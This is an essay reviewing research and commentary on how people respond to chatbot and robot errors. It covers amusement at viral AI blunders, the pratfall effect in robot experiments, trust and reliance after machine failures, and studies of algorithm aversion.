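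When the claim was false, it seems morally fine to be glad that customers found out, at least for someone who doesn't hope the staff lose their jobs. The pleasure may also be useful if companies respond to ridicule by improving their products or making more modest claims. Google made changes after the glue advice spread. But a company can fix the famous example and leave similar errors alone, so the argument needs evidence that ridicule improves performance on questions that never became famous.

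### Does the pleasure teach people anything?

Checking a chatbot's answers is dull, and people might do more of it if they enjoyed catching errors. This is a practical argument for taking pleasure in noticing a mistake. But the reward is rare. If a chatbot is right 95% of the time, people who check twenty answers will find one error on average, and more than a third of them will find none. The reward will become rarer as chatbots improve. Rare rewards may still be enough, since slot machines keep people playing with rare and unpredictable wins.

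A more serious difficulty is that the pleasure rewards finding errors, and people can find errors without checking any answers they would have relied on. The quickest way to get another laugh is to ask about another word, such as "cranberry". A user could spend an evening collecting spelling mistakes and then accept a wrong answer about tax. Someone who enjoys catching errors might also reject right answers, which would do her more harm than good if the system is accurate. The argument succeeds only if people who have enjoyed catching an error then check more of the answers that matter to them, and reject more of the wrong ones without rejecting many more of the right ones.

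Pride in noticing a mistake is fitting only if noticing it was an achievement. Most children who can read could see that "strawberry" has three r's, but someone who found the extra day in Gemini's small-boats total would have earned some pride. The errors that are most fun to share are often easy to spot, so people have the least reason to be proud of catching them.

*In praise of glitches*, by the scientist and writer Samuel Arbesman, makes a broader case for enjoying errors. Arbesman says that bugs delight us and also teach us, because they expose "the gaps between how we thought they worked and how they actually do". One of his examples is the June 2021 failure of Fastly, a company that stores and delivers web pages for sites such as CNN and Reddit. Many large websites went down with it, and many people learned that the company existed. He also mentions Clifford Pickover, a researcher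 whose programming mistake produced pictures that looked like microscopic organisms. Instead of just correcting the mistake, Pickover investigated it and found a new set of equations for making such images.

Some of Arbesman's examples are fun. When Microsoft Flight Simulator came out in 2020, players found an impossibly tall, narrow skyscraper in Australia and an office complex in place of Buckingham Palace. The list of corrections to the game Dwarf Fortress includes "Giraffe is trainable for war". As a child, Arbesman watched an error in a skiing game turn part of the screen into gibberish, and was fascinated that a small mistake could change so much. He makes an exception for failures that have drastic consequences or affect essential services, so his defense of amusement doesn't cover dangerous medical advice.

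If Arbesman is right, the pleasure is fitting because the glitch is funny or beautiful, and useful because it makes people curious. But people may draw the wrong lesson from a funny error. In MIT's *Processing our technological angst through humor*, the literary scholar Benjamin Mangrum says that comedy is sometimes a way to enjoy the messiness of technology and sometimes "neatly wraps it up in a lesson" that is tidier than the facts. The usual lesson drawn from the "strawberry" error is that models process text as tokens instead of letters. This may be part of the reason for the error, but it doesn't obviously explain how Llama 4 Scout could spell the word out correctly and still count two r's.

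Pickover could also find the mistake by reading his own code, while a chatbot's user has no code that would explain a particular answer. She can still experiment by changing the word and asking again, as the people who tried "cranberry" did. We could test Arbesman's claim by asking people who had enjoyed a glitch to predict which similar questions the system would get wrong. If they predicted no better than people who had never seen the glitch, enjoying it would not have taught them how the system works.

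### Laughing at AI and underrating it

The blunders that people remember and share are a biased sample of a machine's answers. Suppose a chatbot gives 950 right answers and 50 wrong ones, and people share ten of the wrong answers but only two of the right ones. Anyone who judged the chatbot by the shared answers would think it was wrong five times in six, when it was wrong one time in twenty.

Eldering, in *Laughing at AI Won't Stop What's Coming*, thinks something like this is happening with "AI fails", a popular genre of clips that includes ChatGPT advising someone to walk to a car wash. He argues that people who share the clips believe they are exposing AI's limits but may be in denial about how fast it is improving. Early cars often broke down or got stuck in the mud, he says, and sceptics took this as proof that cars would never replace horses. Meanwhile, AI models draft legal briefs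 and summarise hundreds of pages of medical records.

The comparison with cars shows that a technology can succeed after a ridiculous start, but not how often this happens, because Eldering's other examples, aeroplanes and computers, also succeeded. People have also laughed at plenty of inventions that failed. He gives no data on what the people who share the clips believe about AI. Some of them probably think highly of it, which would make its errors funnier to them.

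Sarkar sees a similar risk when people use stupid answers to dismiss worries about jobs, saying that AI "can't even spell strawberry". But he thinks we can charitably expect most people to tell a viral joke from the state of the technology. A person can laugh at the car wash advice and still use the same chatbot to write software.

One could also reply that a single failure should sometimes outweigh many successes. The blog post *why do people focus on failure* (2024) answers an AI enthusiast who complained that people dwell on a few minor mistakes. It retells a pub joke about a man who built the village's houses, repaired its cars and helped design its school, but whose neighbours remember him only for having sex with a sheep. The point is reasonable when a failure does much more harm than a success does good. Suppose each right answer from a chatbot saves five minutes and each wrong one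 loses an eight-hour working day. A chatbot that is right 99 times in 100 would save 495 minutes and lose 480, so it would barely be worth using. If it were right 98 times in 100, it would lose almost twice as much time as it saved.

This justifies paying attention to harmful failures, but people mostly share failures because they are funny. A miscounted word does almost no harm, so it shouldn't outweigh even a few good answers. The objection to laughing therefore holds only if seeing a biased sample of blunders makes people underestimate a system's accuracy and reject right answers as a result.

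### Mocking the person who would believe it

The opposite danger is that people overrate themselves. Sarkar draws on the philosopher Robert Pfaller to explain why people who share a stupid answer imagine a naive user. Pfaller thought that people who record television programmes and never watch them are satisfied because some anonymous, naive observer might believe they had enjoyed the programme. Sarkar suggests that the imagined user plays a similar part, because people are anxious that they might be naive and so assign the naivety to someone else.

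If he is right, laughing could hide people's own weakness from them. Suppose someone sees ten viral errors and recognises them all. They may conclude that they are good at spotting errors, but these went viral because almost anyone could recognise them. If they would catch only three of ten wrong drug doses, their confidence is badly misplaced. Their pride is unwarranted, since they have done nothing difficult, and it is harmful if it leads them to stop checking. The mockery is also somewhat unkind, because some people lack the background to recognise a bad answer.

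However, the same joke may make someone more careful if they identify with the naive user and think, "I might have believed that if it had been about pensions." An experiment could show some people a series of viral blunders, ask everyone how well they expect to spot errors, and then give them all answers containing ordinary, hidden errors. The objection that such jokes make people complacent would gain support if those who had seen the blunders were more confident than the others but caught no more errors.

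### Errors with victims, and contempt

A machine's error can harm someone even if it is funny. A client can suffer when a lawyer files a document citing cases that a chatbot invented, however absurd the case names may be. The philosopher Berys Gaut offers a partial defence of people who are amused by such things. He imagines Joe, who often does funny things without meaning to but has a fragile ego. Gaut says it may be entirely proper to be amused by Joe's antics and still wrong to laugh at them. Similarly, the lawyer's colleague might find the invented cases funny but not laugh in front of the client.

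This defends the amusement only if amusement can be a fitting response to an error that did harm. Anyone who thinks that being amused by something includes judging it harmless will say that the colleague is overlooking the harm to the client. Her other pleasures don't face this problem, because she could be glad that the judge exposed an oversold product, or proud of having found the false citations herself, while still feeling sorry for the client.

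People can often adjust their reaction once they know the consequences, as they did in Berndsen and Feather's experiment on schadenfreude. But people who see a viral screenshot usually laugh before they know the consequences, and they may never learn them. The strength of the objection depends on how often the errors people laugh at have hurt someone, which a collection of screenshots can't show.

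Even if no single laugh does any harm, contempt may become a habit. Immanuel Kant held that people who are cruel to animals become hard towards other people, and one could worry that sneering at a chatbot every day has the same effect. A chatbot apologises and explains itself in ordinary language, so sneering at it is more like sneering at a person than swearing at a printer is. Contempt for a chatbot also seems misplaced. We despise a braggart because he should have known better than to boast, and it is doubtful that this is true of a chatbot.

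The obvious reply is that most people who laugh at chatbots don't feel contempt for them, and some find the errors endearing. Even people who sneer at machines may not treat other people that way, just as most people who swear at printers presumably don't. To support the worry, researchers would have to show that contempt for machines spreads to people, which would probably mean following the same people for months.

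If the laughter does spread from machines to people, its most likely targets are those who believed the machine. A man who has seen everyone laugh at the imagined fool who put glue on his pizza may not want to admit that he followed a chatbot's bad advice about his medicine. He might then hide the mistake from his doctor, who could have corrected it.

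## Laboratory studies of people with a robot that makes mistakes

Some people find a chatbot's blunders endearing, and people can react the same way to each other's. Aronson, Willerman and Floyd (1966), in *The effect of a pratfall on increasing interpersonal attractiveness*, played students a recording of a man trying out for a quiz team. He answered either nearly all of the hard questions or fewer than half of them, and in some versions he also spilled coffee over himself. The accident made the excellent candidate more attractive to listeners and the mediocre one less attractive. This is the pratfall effect, and it depends on the person seeming competent first. The researchers suggested that very able people can seem superhuman and distant, and that a mistake makes them seem more human.

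To test for the same effect with robots, a researcher would need a robot that seems capable and one that doesn't, each with and without a blunder. An experiment that compares only a faulty robot with a flawless one can show which people like better, but not whether that preference depends on how capable the faulty robot seems.

### Eight errors in twelve minutes

Mirnig, Stollnberger and colleagues (2017), in *To err is robot*, ran an experiment at the University of Salzburg. Forty-five people, mostly students, each talked to a NAO, a small humanoid robot on a desk. A researcher hidden behind a bookshelf controlled the robot. The robot worked flawlessly for 24 participants and made eight planned errors with each of the other 21.

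The robot first interviewed each participant for about four minutes. In the error group, it fell silent for 15 seconds, interrupted an answer after 2.5 seconds, stopped partway through a word while asking a question, and asked another question six times in a row. It then gave instructions for building things from LEGO for about eight minutes. In the error group, it fell silent again, got stuck on the word "yellow", told participants to throw three blocks on the floor, and repeatedly failed to grasp a LEGO picture they were trying to hand it. Half of these errors were technical failures and half were breaches of social convention, which few researchers had studied. Honig and Oron-Gilad (2018), in *Understanding and Resolving Failures in Human-Robot Interaction*, reviewed 52 studies and found that almost all the errors in them were technical.

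Participants who met the faulty robot gave it an average likeability score of 4.30 out of 5, compared with 3.93 for the flawless one. Mirnig and colleagues had expected the errors to make the robot seem less intelligent, but the two groups' intelligence ratings were almost the same, at 3.33 and 3.23. All 21 people who met the faulty robot noticed its errors; 18 reacted visibly, and the other three mentioned the errors in an interview afterwards. When a researcher asked about the mistakes, ten participants said something positive, such as that they were funny, and seven said something negative, such as that they were confusing.

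The difference in likeability was only just statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.044). If the errors had no effect on liking, a difference at least this large would occur about 4% of the time. Mirnig and colleagues also compared the groups on two other ratings, how intelligent and how human-like the robot seemed. Making more comparisons raises the chance that one will look significant by luck, and a common correction for three comparisons would require a p-value below 0.017. The result is suggestive but would need repeating with more people.

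Mirnig and colleagues say their finding confirms the pratfall effect. But they didn't vary how competent the robot seemed, so we can't tell whether errors would have made a robot that seemed stupid more likeable by just as much. The results also fit poorly with Aronson and colleagues' explanation. If mistakes made the robot likeable by making it seem more human, the faulty robot should have scored higher for human-likeness. It scored slightly lower, 1.97 compared with 2.33, although that difference could easily be due to chance. One participant said it would have been scary if everything had gone smoothly, because that would have been too human-like. For this person, the errors seem to have helped by making the robot less human.

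An experiment by Gompei and Umemuro (2015), which Mirnig and colleagues summarise, fits the condition about competence somewhat better. Speech errors seemed to make a robot appear less sincere when they came early in a conversation and more familiar when they came later. Perhaps people excuse a robot's mistakes only after it has made a good impression. But sincerity and familiarity are different qualities, and neither is the same as likeability.

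People may have liked the faulty NAO for simpler reasons. A robot that completes ten questions and ten building tasks without error may just be dull. In a 2010 study by Short and colleagues, people were more socially engaged with a robot that cheated at rock-paper-scissors than with one that played fair. People may also grow fond of a robot by helping it. *Errors and mistakes in human-robot interactions* (Giuliani, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which a humanoid robot malfunctioned during games of noughts and crosses, and the human players responded with physical repairs and emotional care. NAO's failure to grasp the LEGO picture gave participants a similar chance to be patient with it. They told it to grasp about four times on average, and one participant did so seven times.

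The errors also had only minor consequences for participants, who had to wait a few seconds or hear a sentence again. They lost no money, and nobody needed the things they were building. Most of them had never dealt with a robot before, and Mirnig and colleagues suspect that the novelty kept some of them patient. A person who relied on the same robot to hand her a glass of water every evening would probably soon find its failure to grasp things less charming.

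People judge a robot more harshly when they imagine its errors affecting someone. In an online survey by Lee and colleagues (2010), a service robot's mistake had a strong negative effect on ratings of both the robot and the service, although an apology or another attempt to make amends improved them. In a survey by Brooks and colleagues (2016), respondents rated autonomous robots whose failures affected a person as less pleasing, less competent and less trustworthy than robots that worked. Respondents in both surveys judged descriptions, though, so they had no chance to be amused by a robot in front of them.

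### Enjoying the robot and doing worse

In *Errare humanum est* (Ragni, Rudenko and colleagues, 2016), a person and a robot competed at reasoning and memory, and the robot either made mistakes or played without any. These mistakes concerned the task itself, whereas NAO's errors didn't show that it was bad at its job of asking questions and giving instructions. Mirnig and colleagues report that when the robot made mistakes, people enjoyed the interaction more but rated the robot less competent, reliable and intelligent, and performed worse themselves.

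The greater enjoyment may have come mostly from winning rather than from the errors themselves, since it is more fun to compete against someone you can beat, and a robot that gets answers wrong is easier to beat. This would be closer to the pleasure of a rival's setback than to the pratfall effect. Researchers could separate the two explanations by having the robot sometimes make mistakes that didn't affect the score, such as mispronouncing a word. If people enjoyed those just as much, winning couldn't be the whole explanation.

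The reason people did worse against a faulty opponent is less obvious. They may have relaxed because they didn't need to try as hard, or the mistakes may have distracted them. In an earlier experiment without any competition, Salem and colleagues (2013) also found that people liked a robot better when its gestures didn't match what it was saying than when they matched or when it made none, but did worse at the task. Distraction probably explains that result, since a mismatched gesture gives the listener misleading information. In both experiments, a designer who judged the robot only by how much people liked or enjoyed it would have chosen the version that made them perform worse.

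Errors don't always make a machine more likeable. Giuliani and colleagues describe an experiment in which people worked with an automated partner on a simulated house move. When the partner failed, people trusted and liked it less, and became less reliable partners themselves. In this experiment, a failure set back a job the person was also trying to finish, whereas in Ragni's experiment the machine's errors helped the person win.

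### Following a robot that has failed

People can trust a robot less because of its errors and still do what it asks. In a 2015 experiment, *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?*, Salem, Lakatos and colleagues had participants interact with a home companion robot that behaved either correctly or faultily. The robot then made unusual requests, such as asking them to throw away someone else's post. Participants rated the faulty robot as less trustworthy and less reliable. But according to Mirnig and colleagues, the faults did not affect how well participants performed the task, and people went along with unusual requests as long as the results weren't fatal and could be undone.

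The NAO experiment had a similar result. After making four errors in the interview, the robot told people in the error group to throw LEGO blocks on the floor. Of the 19 whose sessions were on video, 17 threw the blocks and the other two bent down and placed them there.

Neither result is very good evidence about reliance. People who throw blocks on the floor are obeying a request, which they can do without any view on whether the robot is right. They may also assume that the researchers approve of whatever the robot says, in which case they are trusting the researchers. To measure reliance on a robot, we need a situation where its advice could be wrong and people would be worse off for following wrong advice.

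In a simulation by Robinette and colleagues (2014), a robot guided people out of a dangerous building. Their attitude towards the robot got significantly worse after its first error, but this didn't affect whether they decided to follow it the next time. The same group later tried this with a real robot, a fire alarm and artificial smoke. All 26 participants followed the robot in the apparent emergency, although half of them had watched it guide people badly minutes before.

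These people appeared to be taking a risk on a robot they had seen fail. Some may have guessed that a university wouldn't put them in a real fire. Others may have thought that an emergency robot would be better at emergencies than at showing visitors around, a reasonable assumption about a machine with uneven abilities. An alarm also leaves little time to weigh the alternatives. In Lee and See's terms, the circumstances may have mattered more than people's trust in the robot.

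### Polite robots and dropped bottles

*Politeness cannot make up for robots' errors* (Kumar, Itzhak and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments on which errors people mind and whether they forgive a polite robot more easily. One group of 30 engineering students worked with a robot arm that brought them coloured cubes to stack. Another group, with 29 students in the final analysis, used a wheeled robot to collect letters from three rooms and form a word. Each student worked with a polite and a strict version of the robot, both with and without errors. After each version, they rated their enjoyment and trust from 1 to 5. The table gives the median ratings.

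| Version of the robot | Arm: enjoyment | Arm: trust | Wheeled robot: enjoyment | Wheeled robot: trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite, no errors | 4.5 | 5 | 4.5 | 5 |
| Strict, no errors | 3.5 | 5 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Polite, with errors | 2 | 1.25 | 4 | 4 |
| Strict, with errors | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4 |

People enjoyed the arm much less and trusted it less when it made errors, and politeness didn't help. With the wheeled robot, people rated the polite version with errors at least as highly as the strict version without them, and the small differences could be chance. Kumar and colleagues conclude that in both tasks people preferred a strict robot that worked to a polite one that made errors, but the ratings support this only for the arm.

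The comparison between polite and strict errors is also not quite fair, because the robot made a different kind of error in each condition. In the polite condition, students chose a colour and the robot brought a different one, while in the strict condition they had no choice and the robot brought the cubes in an inconvenient order. Asking for a black cube and getting a red one is more annoying than getting cubes in an awkward order, however friendly the greeting. The polite condition's lower ratings may therefore reflect the kind of error, and the difference between the two faulty conditions wasn't statistically significant.

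The results for the arm are almost the opposite of those for NAO. Two differences between the experiments seem more important than how serious the errors were or how easily people could correct them. The arm failed at its only task, while NAO mostly failed at conversational manners. Every student in Kumar's experiment also met a version that worked, whereas participants in Salzburg met only one version of NAO, so those who got the faulty one had nothing to compare it with. Kumar and colleagues suggest that people mind errors less when they can easily correct them, but a wrong cube is minor and easy to correct, and the arm's errors lowered ratings most.

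*Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (Violette, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared how different kinds of failure affect people's expectations of a robot. The researchers showed 326 people online videos of a robot arm that was supposed to put a plastic water bottle in the bin. Before each video, participants bet two dollars of their payment on either the robot or a coin toss, and said how confident they were. The researchers combined the bet and the confidence rating into a score from −5 (very confident in the coin) to +5 (very confident in the robot), which they call perceived reliability. This is very close to trust, since both are expectations about whether the machine will succeed.

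The score fell by an average of 3.4 points after the arm failed to pick up the bottle, and by 2.5 points after it froze for 15 seconds. Picking up the wrong object lowered the score less, by 1.7 points when the arm put a marker pen in a mug, by 0.7 when it put a stapler in the bin, and not at all when it threw away a reusable thermos flask. Of the people who saw it throw away the flask, 42% thought the robot had done what it was supposed to do. These differences are large, but the evidence that the kind of failure matters was weak after the researchers corrected for running several tests.

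If the pattern is real, people more readily forgive a machine that smoothly does the wrong thing than one that visibly has trouble doing the right thing. One participant who had seen the robot put the stapler in the bin wrote that they believed in the robot's abilities but weren't sure it would pick up the right item. That distinction is sensible, but a robot that smoothly throws away the wrong item can do more damage than one that freezes.

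The two failures that lowered people's expectations most resemble two of NAO's errors. NAO also fell silent for 15 seconds and failed to grasp something, yet people liked it better than the flawless version. The Salzburg participants did not have to bet on whether NAO would manage the next task. Perhaps they would have bet against it and still liked it.

People's expectations recovered quickly. After two videos in which the arm succeeded, 95% of participants bet on it with at least moderate confidence. Those who had seen only a failure in their first video still scored lower than the others, at 3.9 compared with 4.6. Giuliani and colleagues describe a similar recovery among people using a wearable device that helped them grip objects. Users' trust fell when the device made errors they could correct, and rose again once it worked reliably. In both studies the researchers decided when the machine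 failed. Förster, Romeo and colleagues (2023), in *Working with troubles and failures in conversation between humans and robots*, point out that most experiments on robot failure work this way, while failures in ordinary use can happen at any moment. Two successes in a row may reassure someone less if their robot has been failing on and off for months.

### What people mean when they laugh

Mirnig and colleagues counted 59 smiles and laughs when the NAO robot made errors, an average of about three for each of the 19 people on video in the error group. We can't treat this as a count of how often people were amused, because the researchers counted smiles and laughs together, and only for the faulty robot. People may also smile a lot at a small humanoid robot that makes no mistakes, so we don't know how many of the 59 were caused by its errors.

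Some of the laughter was probably amusement, since participants later called the mistakes funny. A robot stuck on "yellow, yellow, yellow" is incongruous and harmless, as several theories of humour require. But people also laugh when they are embarrassed. Mirnig and colleagues interpreted the laughter and glances after the order to throw blocks on the floor as signs of slight discomfort, because participants knew the order was odd. One participant had worried that a mistake was their own, and someone with that worry might laugh nervously at an error they didn't find funny.

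Laughter can also be a way of telling others that something has gone wrong. Mirnig and colleagues would like robots to detect their own errors from people's reactions. People most often responded to errors by smiling, laughing or shifting their gaze, so these seem the most promising signals. Laughter could serve as a signal whether the person is amused or embarrassed, as long as it is more common after errors than at other times.

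To learn whether errors please people, researchers need to know how much of the laughter is amusement and how much is embarrassment. The simplest way to find out would be to stop after each error and ask participants how amused and how awkward they felt. Researchers could also tell half of the participants in advance that any faults would be the robot's and not theirs. This group should laugh less than the others if much of the laughter is embarrassment about having done something wrong, and about as much if it is mostly amusement.

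### Pleasure and later reliance

None of these experiments measured both how much people enjoyed a machine's error and whether the same people relied on the machine afterwards. Kumar's students rated their enjoyment and trust, but the researchers didn't give them a later chance to accept or reject the robot's advice. Violette's participants bet money on the robot's next attempt, but nobody asked whether they had enjoyed watching it fail. In Salzburg, the researchers measured liking, but they recorded whether people obeyed an odd order only for the faulty robot. Nearly everyone obeyed, so there is no way to tell whether the people who liked the robot most were the most willing to obey.

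We can't fill this gap by combining results from different experiments. Suppose 60% of people in one study laugh when a robot makes an error, and 60% of people in another follow a robot they have seen fail. If the same figures held in a single group, the share who did both could be anything from 20% to 60%. At 20%, people who laughed would be much less likely than the others to follow the robot. At 60%, everyone who laughed would follow it and nobody else would.

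A study that measured both enjoyment of a robot's mistakes and reliance on the robot in the same people could still mislead us, because cheerful people might laugh more and also be more willing to go along with a robot, without the laughter having any effect. A better experiment would vary the pleasure. Everyone could see a robot adviser make one equally serious mistake, in a comic form for half of them and a dull form for the rest. They would rate how much they had enjoyed it, then answer a series of questions for money, with the robot giving some right advice and some wrong. If the group that saw the comic mistake accepted more of the wrong advice, the pleasure would have made them less careful. If they rejected more of the wrong advice and no more of the right advice, it would have helped them judge the advice better.

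## Experiments on what people do after seeing a machine err

Researchers can test how an error affects reliance by letting people watch a machine perform and then asking them to bet money on it. The best-known experiments of this kind used forecasting programs instead of robots, and the errors were ordinary wrong numbers that weren't funny. These experiments popularized the term "algorithm aversion", which means preferring a human judge to a more accurate algorithm, especially after seeing the algorithm err.

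### Betting on a model or on yourself

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies with 2,367 participants. In the first, people played a business school admissions officer. They saw facts about real past applicants, such as test scores and interview ratings, and forecast each one's performance as a percentile among classmates. A statistical model made forecasts from the same facts.

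The researchers randomly divided people into four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and learned the true result after each. Another watched the model make 15 forecasts, a third saw both their own forecasts and the model's, and the fourth had no practice. Everyone then made a single choice between using their own forecasts or the model's to determine their pay for ten more applicants. They earned a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth. They could not adjust the model's forecasts, though people in some later experiments could.

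Participants would have earned $1.78 on average by using the model's forecasts, compared with $1.38 by using their own. But those who had seen the model perform were much less likely to choose it. If about half of all participants chose the model, the reported test statistics imply that the share who chose it was about 40 percentage points lower among people who had seen both the model's results and their own than among people who had not seen the model's results.

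The effect also appeared in another study, where participants chose between the model's forecasts and those of an earlier participant instead of their own. The same calculation gives a gap of about 24 points. Two further studies used a different task, ranking American states by their number of departing airline passengers. People made nearly twice as much error as the model, yet seeing the model perform still lowered the share of participants who chose it by about 13 points in one study and 16 in the other.

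Across the five studies, 83% of the people who saw both forecasters saw the model make smaller errors on average in the practice round. Even these people were less likely to bet on the model than people who had never seen it perform, although in the smaller airline study this difference could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.111). Dietvorst and colleagues had found weaker results in some similar earlier studies, so they repeated the airline study with 1,036 people and found the effect again.

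Some people still choose an algorithm after seeing it err. In the larger airline study, some participants thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect forecast. Of these, 55% chose the model after seeing it perform, compared with 63% of those who had not seen it perform. More than a third of those who had not seen it perform rejected it without having seen it make a mistake.

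### What people learned from the mistakes

Losing confidence in the model was partly reasonable. In the first study, people who hadn't seen it perform guessed that it would come within five percentiles of the truth about 47% of the time. People who had watched only the model guessed 28%, and people who had seen both forecasters guessed 37%. The real figure was about 18%. Watching the model err therefore made people's estimates more accurate, though still too high.

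The model wasn't very accurate in absolute terms either. If the applicants' true percentiles were evenly spread, someone who guessed "50" every time would be wrong by 25 percentiles on average. The model was wrong by about 22, so people who were unimpressed after watching it had reason to be.

Participants did not realize how poor their own forecasts were. Their forecasts were off by about 27 percentiles, so they would have done slightly better by always answering "50". They came within five percentiles about 14% of the time, but those who had seen both forecasters' results still estimated their own figure at 32%. Seeing the model's results lowered confidence in the model in all four studies that tested this. Seeing the human's results clearly lowered confidence in the human only in the study where the human was someone other than the participant.

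People who had seen the model perform usually did not think that the human was better, either. In the first study, those who had seen both forecasters were about equally confident in each, at 2.63 out of 5 for the model and 2.66 for themselves. Across the studies, most people who were equally confident in the two bet on the human, especially if they had seen the model perform. It seems that the model had to be clearly better for people to choose it.

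This may be why the effect on choices was so large. Suppose someone rates the model at 55 and herself at 50, and a few visible errors lower the model's rating to 49. She would now choose her own forecast over the model's, even though her opinion of the model has dropped only slightly. A study that records only which forecaster people choose would show the same result for her as for someone who now thinks the model is worthless.

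### How much should one error matter?

We can work out how much one error should lower someone's expectations. If a person starts out thinking every success rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely (a uniform prior), then after seeing *s* successes in *n* trials, she should expect the next trial to succeed with probability (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2).

Under Laplace's rule of succession, a user who has seen a program succeed 18 times in 20 estimates its chance of succeeding next time at 19/22, or about 86%. One more failure lowers her estimate to 19/23, or about 83%, a drop of about 4 percentage points. If she has never seen the program before, she starts at 1/2, and a single failure lowers her estimate to 1/3, a drop of about 17 points.

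People who react more strongly to a machine's error than to a person's identical error aren't necessarily being unfair, because they may know the person well and the machine hardly at all. Someone who has followed a colleague's restaurant tips for ten years should forgive one bad meal more readily than someone trying a new app. To show that people hold machines to a harsher standard, an experiment has to give them equally good evidence about the machine and the person. Participants in Dietvorst's studies who saw both the person and the model make forecasts had such evidence for that task, and it favoured the model.

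A person who thinks that a machine is either perfect or broken will react in a third way. After one failure, she concludes that the machine is broken and expects it to fail every time. She would be right to give up on it if those were the only two possibilities, but she is wrong to assume that they are, because a machine can also fail only some of the time.

Even a less extreme version of this belief can make a user lose much of her confidence after a single error. Suppose she thinks there is a 90% chance that a program is excellent and succeeds 99% of the time, and a 10% chance that it is poor and succeeds half the time. She expects it to succeed about 94% of the time. After one failure, the chance that it is excellent falls to about 15%, because excellent programs so rarely fail, and she should expect a success rate of only 57%. A user with high expectations can therefore judge a program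 more harshly after an error than someone who expected little.

This way of thinking works well for some machines. A pocket calculator that gives one wrong sum probably has a fault, and we should stop using it. People who have spent years with calculators may assume the same of forecasting models, which will always make some errors because the future is uncertain. The assumption is also a poor one for chatbots, which can do well at one task and fail at another that seems no harder. The formula above treats all trials as alike, so it needs care when applied to chatbots.

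### Do people expect machines to be perfect?

Researchers on automation call this kind of belief the "perfect automation schema". People expect automated systems to perform almost perfectly, so they notice errors and lose trust quickly. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports three studies whose results fit this idea. Students looked at slides of terrain at Fort Sill, Oklahoma, and said whether a camouflaged soldier was present. An automated aid also gave a judgement. At first the students thought the aid was trustworthy and reliable, but after seeing it make errors they distrusted even reliable aids.

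Explaining why the aid might err prevented this. In the calculation above, an explanation adds a third possibility besides perfect and broken. For example, an operator who learns that an aid sometimes mistakes a bush for a soldier can attribute a false alarm to that weakness instead of concluding that the whole system has failed.

However, the explanation increased trust and reliance even when they weren't warranted. This would help people with an accurate aid, who would reject fewer right answers, but people with an inaccurate aid would accept more wrong ones. An explanation that makes errors seem normal doesn't show how common they are, so users also need to know the aid's error rate.

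Other kinds of explanation may not help. The U.S. Army's *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning* describes a study in which people watched several teams, each made up of a soldier and a robot. The robot always explained its actions, and in some trials it also gave the logic behind its decisions. Either way, people who had seen it make an error kept rating it as less reliable even when it made no further errors, and their ratings recovered only slowly. The results may differ from Dzindolet's because the students in that study learned why the machine might be wrong, while the extra information in the Army study was about how the robot reached its decisions. The Army study measured opinions of a robot that other people were using, so it can't show whether the explanations affected reliance.

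This recovery was slower than in Violette and colleagues' robot arm experiment, where nearly everyone was willing to bet on the arm again after two successes. Throwing away a bottle is a simple task, and two successes may be enough to show that an arm can do it. Working alongside a soldier involves many different tasks, so an observer learns less from a few successes.

Rieger, Kugler and colleagues note in *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema* that earlier research supported the idea that people expect machines to be perfect, but more recent research has contradicted it. Dietvorst's results suggest that people expect a great deal, but not perfection. In the larger airline study, people with no experience of the task thought the model would get 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got 6. They expected to get about 17 right themselves, but people got about 2. Both forecasts were much too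 high, so the inexperienced participants may simply have underestimated how hard the task was.

After practice, people lowered the number of states they expected the model and themselves to get right by about half. Those who had seen both forecasters expected the model to get 16 states right and themselves 9. Dietvorst and colleagues considered whether people choose human forecasts because only a human seems to have a chance of being exactly right. These answers are evidence against that explanation, since people in every group thought the model was more likely than the human to make a perfect forecast.

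### The belief that algorithms cannot learn

Dietvorst and colleagues asked participants to compare the model with the human forecaster on various abilities. Participants rated the model better at weighing information consistently and avoiding obvious mistakes, but they rated the human better at learning from mistakes and getting better with practice. Someone might think an algorithm is better today and still prefer a person because they expect the person to improve.

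Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022), in *How to overcome algorithm aversion*, tested whether people avoid algorithms because they believe algorithms are worse than humans at learning from mistakes. In one of their seven studies, 200 people read about either a psychologist or an algorithm that assessed personality traits correctly 80% of the time. Participants rated the psychologist's ability to learn from mistakes at 5.8 out of 7 and the algorithm's at 4.5. They also trusted the psychologist slightly more, at 5.0 compared with 4.6.

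In the next study, some participants saw a record that improved over a year, from 60% correct in the first three months to 70% over six months and 80% over the whole year. Trust in the algorithm rose from about 4.5 to 5.0, matching trust in the psychologist. The improving record did not change trust in the psychologist, perhaps because people already assumed a psychologist would learn.

Reich and colleagues then asked 300 people to choose between a psychologist and an algorithm, and offered them a chance at a one-dollar bonus if they chose the more accurate one. They did not give participants the psychologist's track record.

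| What people read about the algorithm | Share choosing it |
|---|---|
| No record | 26.7% |
| 80% correct, 20% incorrect | 50.5% |
| The same, with improvement over the year | 66.3% |

Telling people that the algorithm was wrong one time in five nearly doubled the share who chose it (second row), which is surprising if people reject algorithms for making errors. But they also learned that it was right four times in five, which may have been better than they had assumed. Reading a summary of errors among many successes seems to affect people differently from watching individual errors happen. Some people may also have preferred the algorithm because they knew its success rate was 80% but didn't know the psychologist's.

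The third row is weaker evidence about learning than it looks, because people could prefer the improving algorithm for its recent accuracy alone. The percentages for six months and a year seem to be running totals. If they are, and the algorithm made the same number of assessments each month, it was right 80% of the time in months four to six and 90% of the time in the second half of the year. The algorithm with the flat record was right 80% of the time.

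A later study largely avoids this problem. One group read that 65% of the artworks an algorithm had selected over two years had sold. Another read that the figure had risen from 55% to 60% and then 65%, so both algorithms ended at the same level. On a scale from 0 (prefer an art curator) to 100 (prefer the algorithm), the average answer was 41 for the flat record and 48 for the rising one. Apparent learning still had a modest effect, but people leaned slightly towards the curator even so.

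The name of a system can affect whether people rely on it. When 200 people could either judge the quality of an artwork themselves or leave it to a program, 43.6% left it to the program when it was called an "algorithm" and 66.7% when it was called a "machine learning algorithm". The second name suggests learning, but it also sounds more modern and sophisticated, so we can't be sure that the suggestion of learning made the difference. Nobody had shown that the program deserved more reliance under either name.

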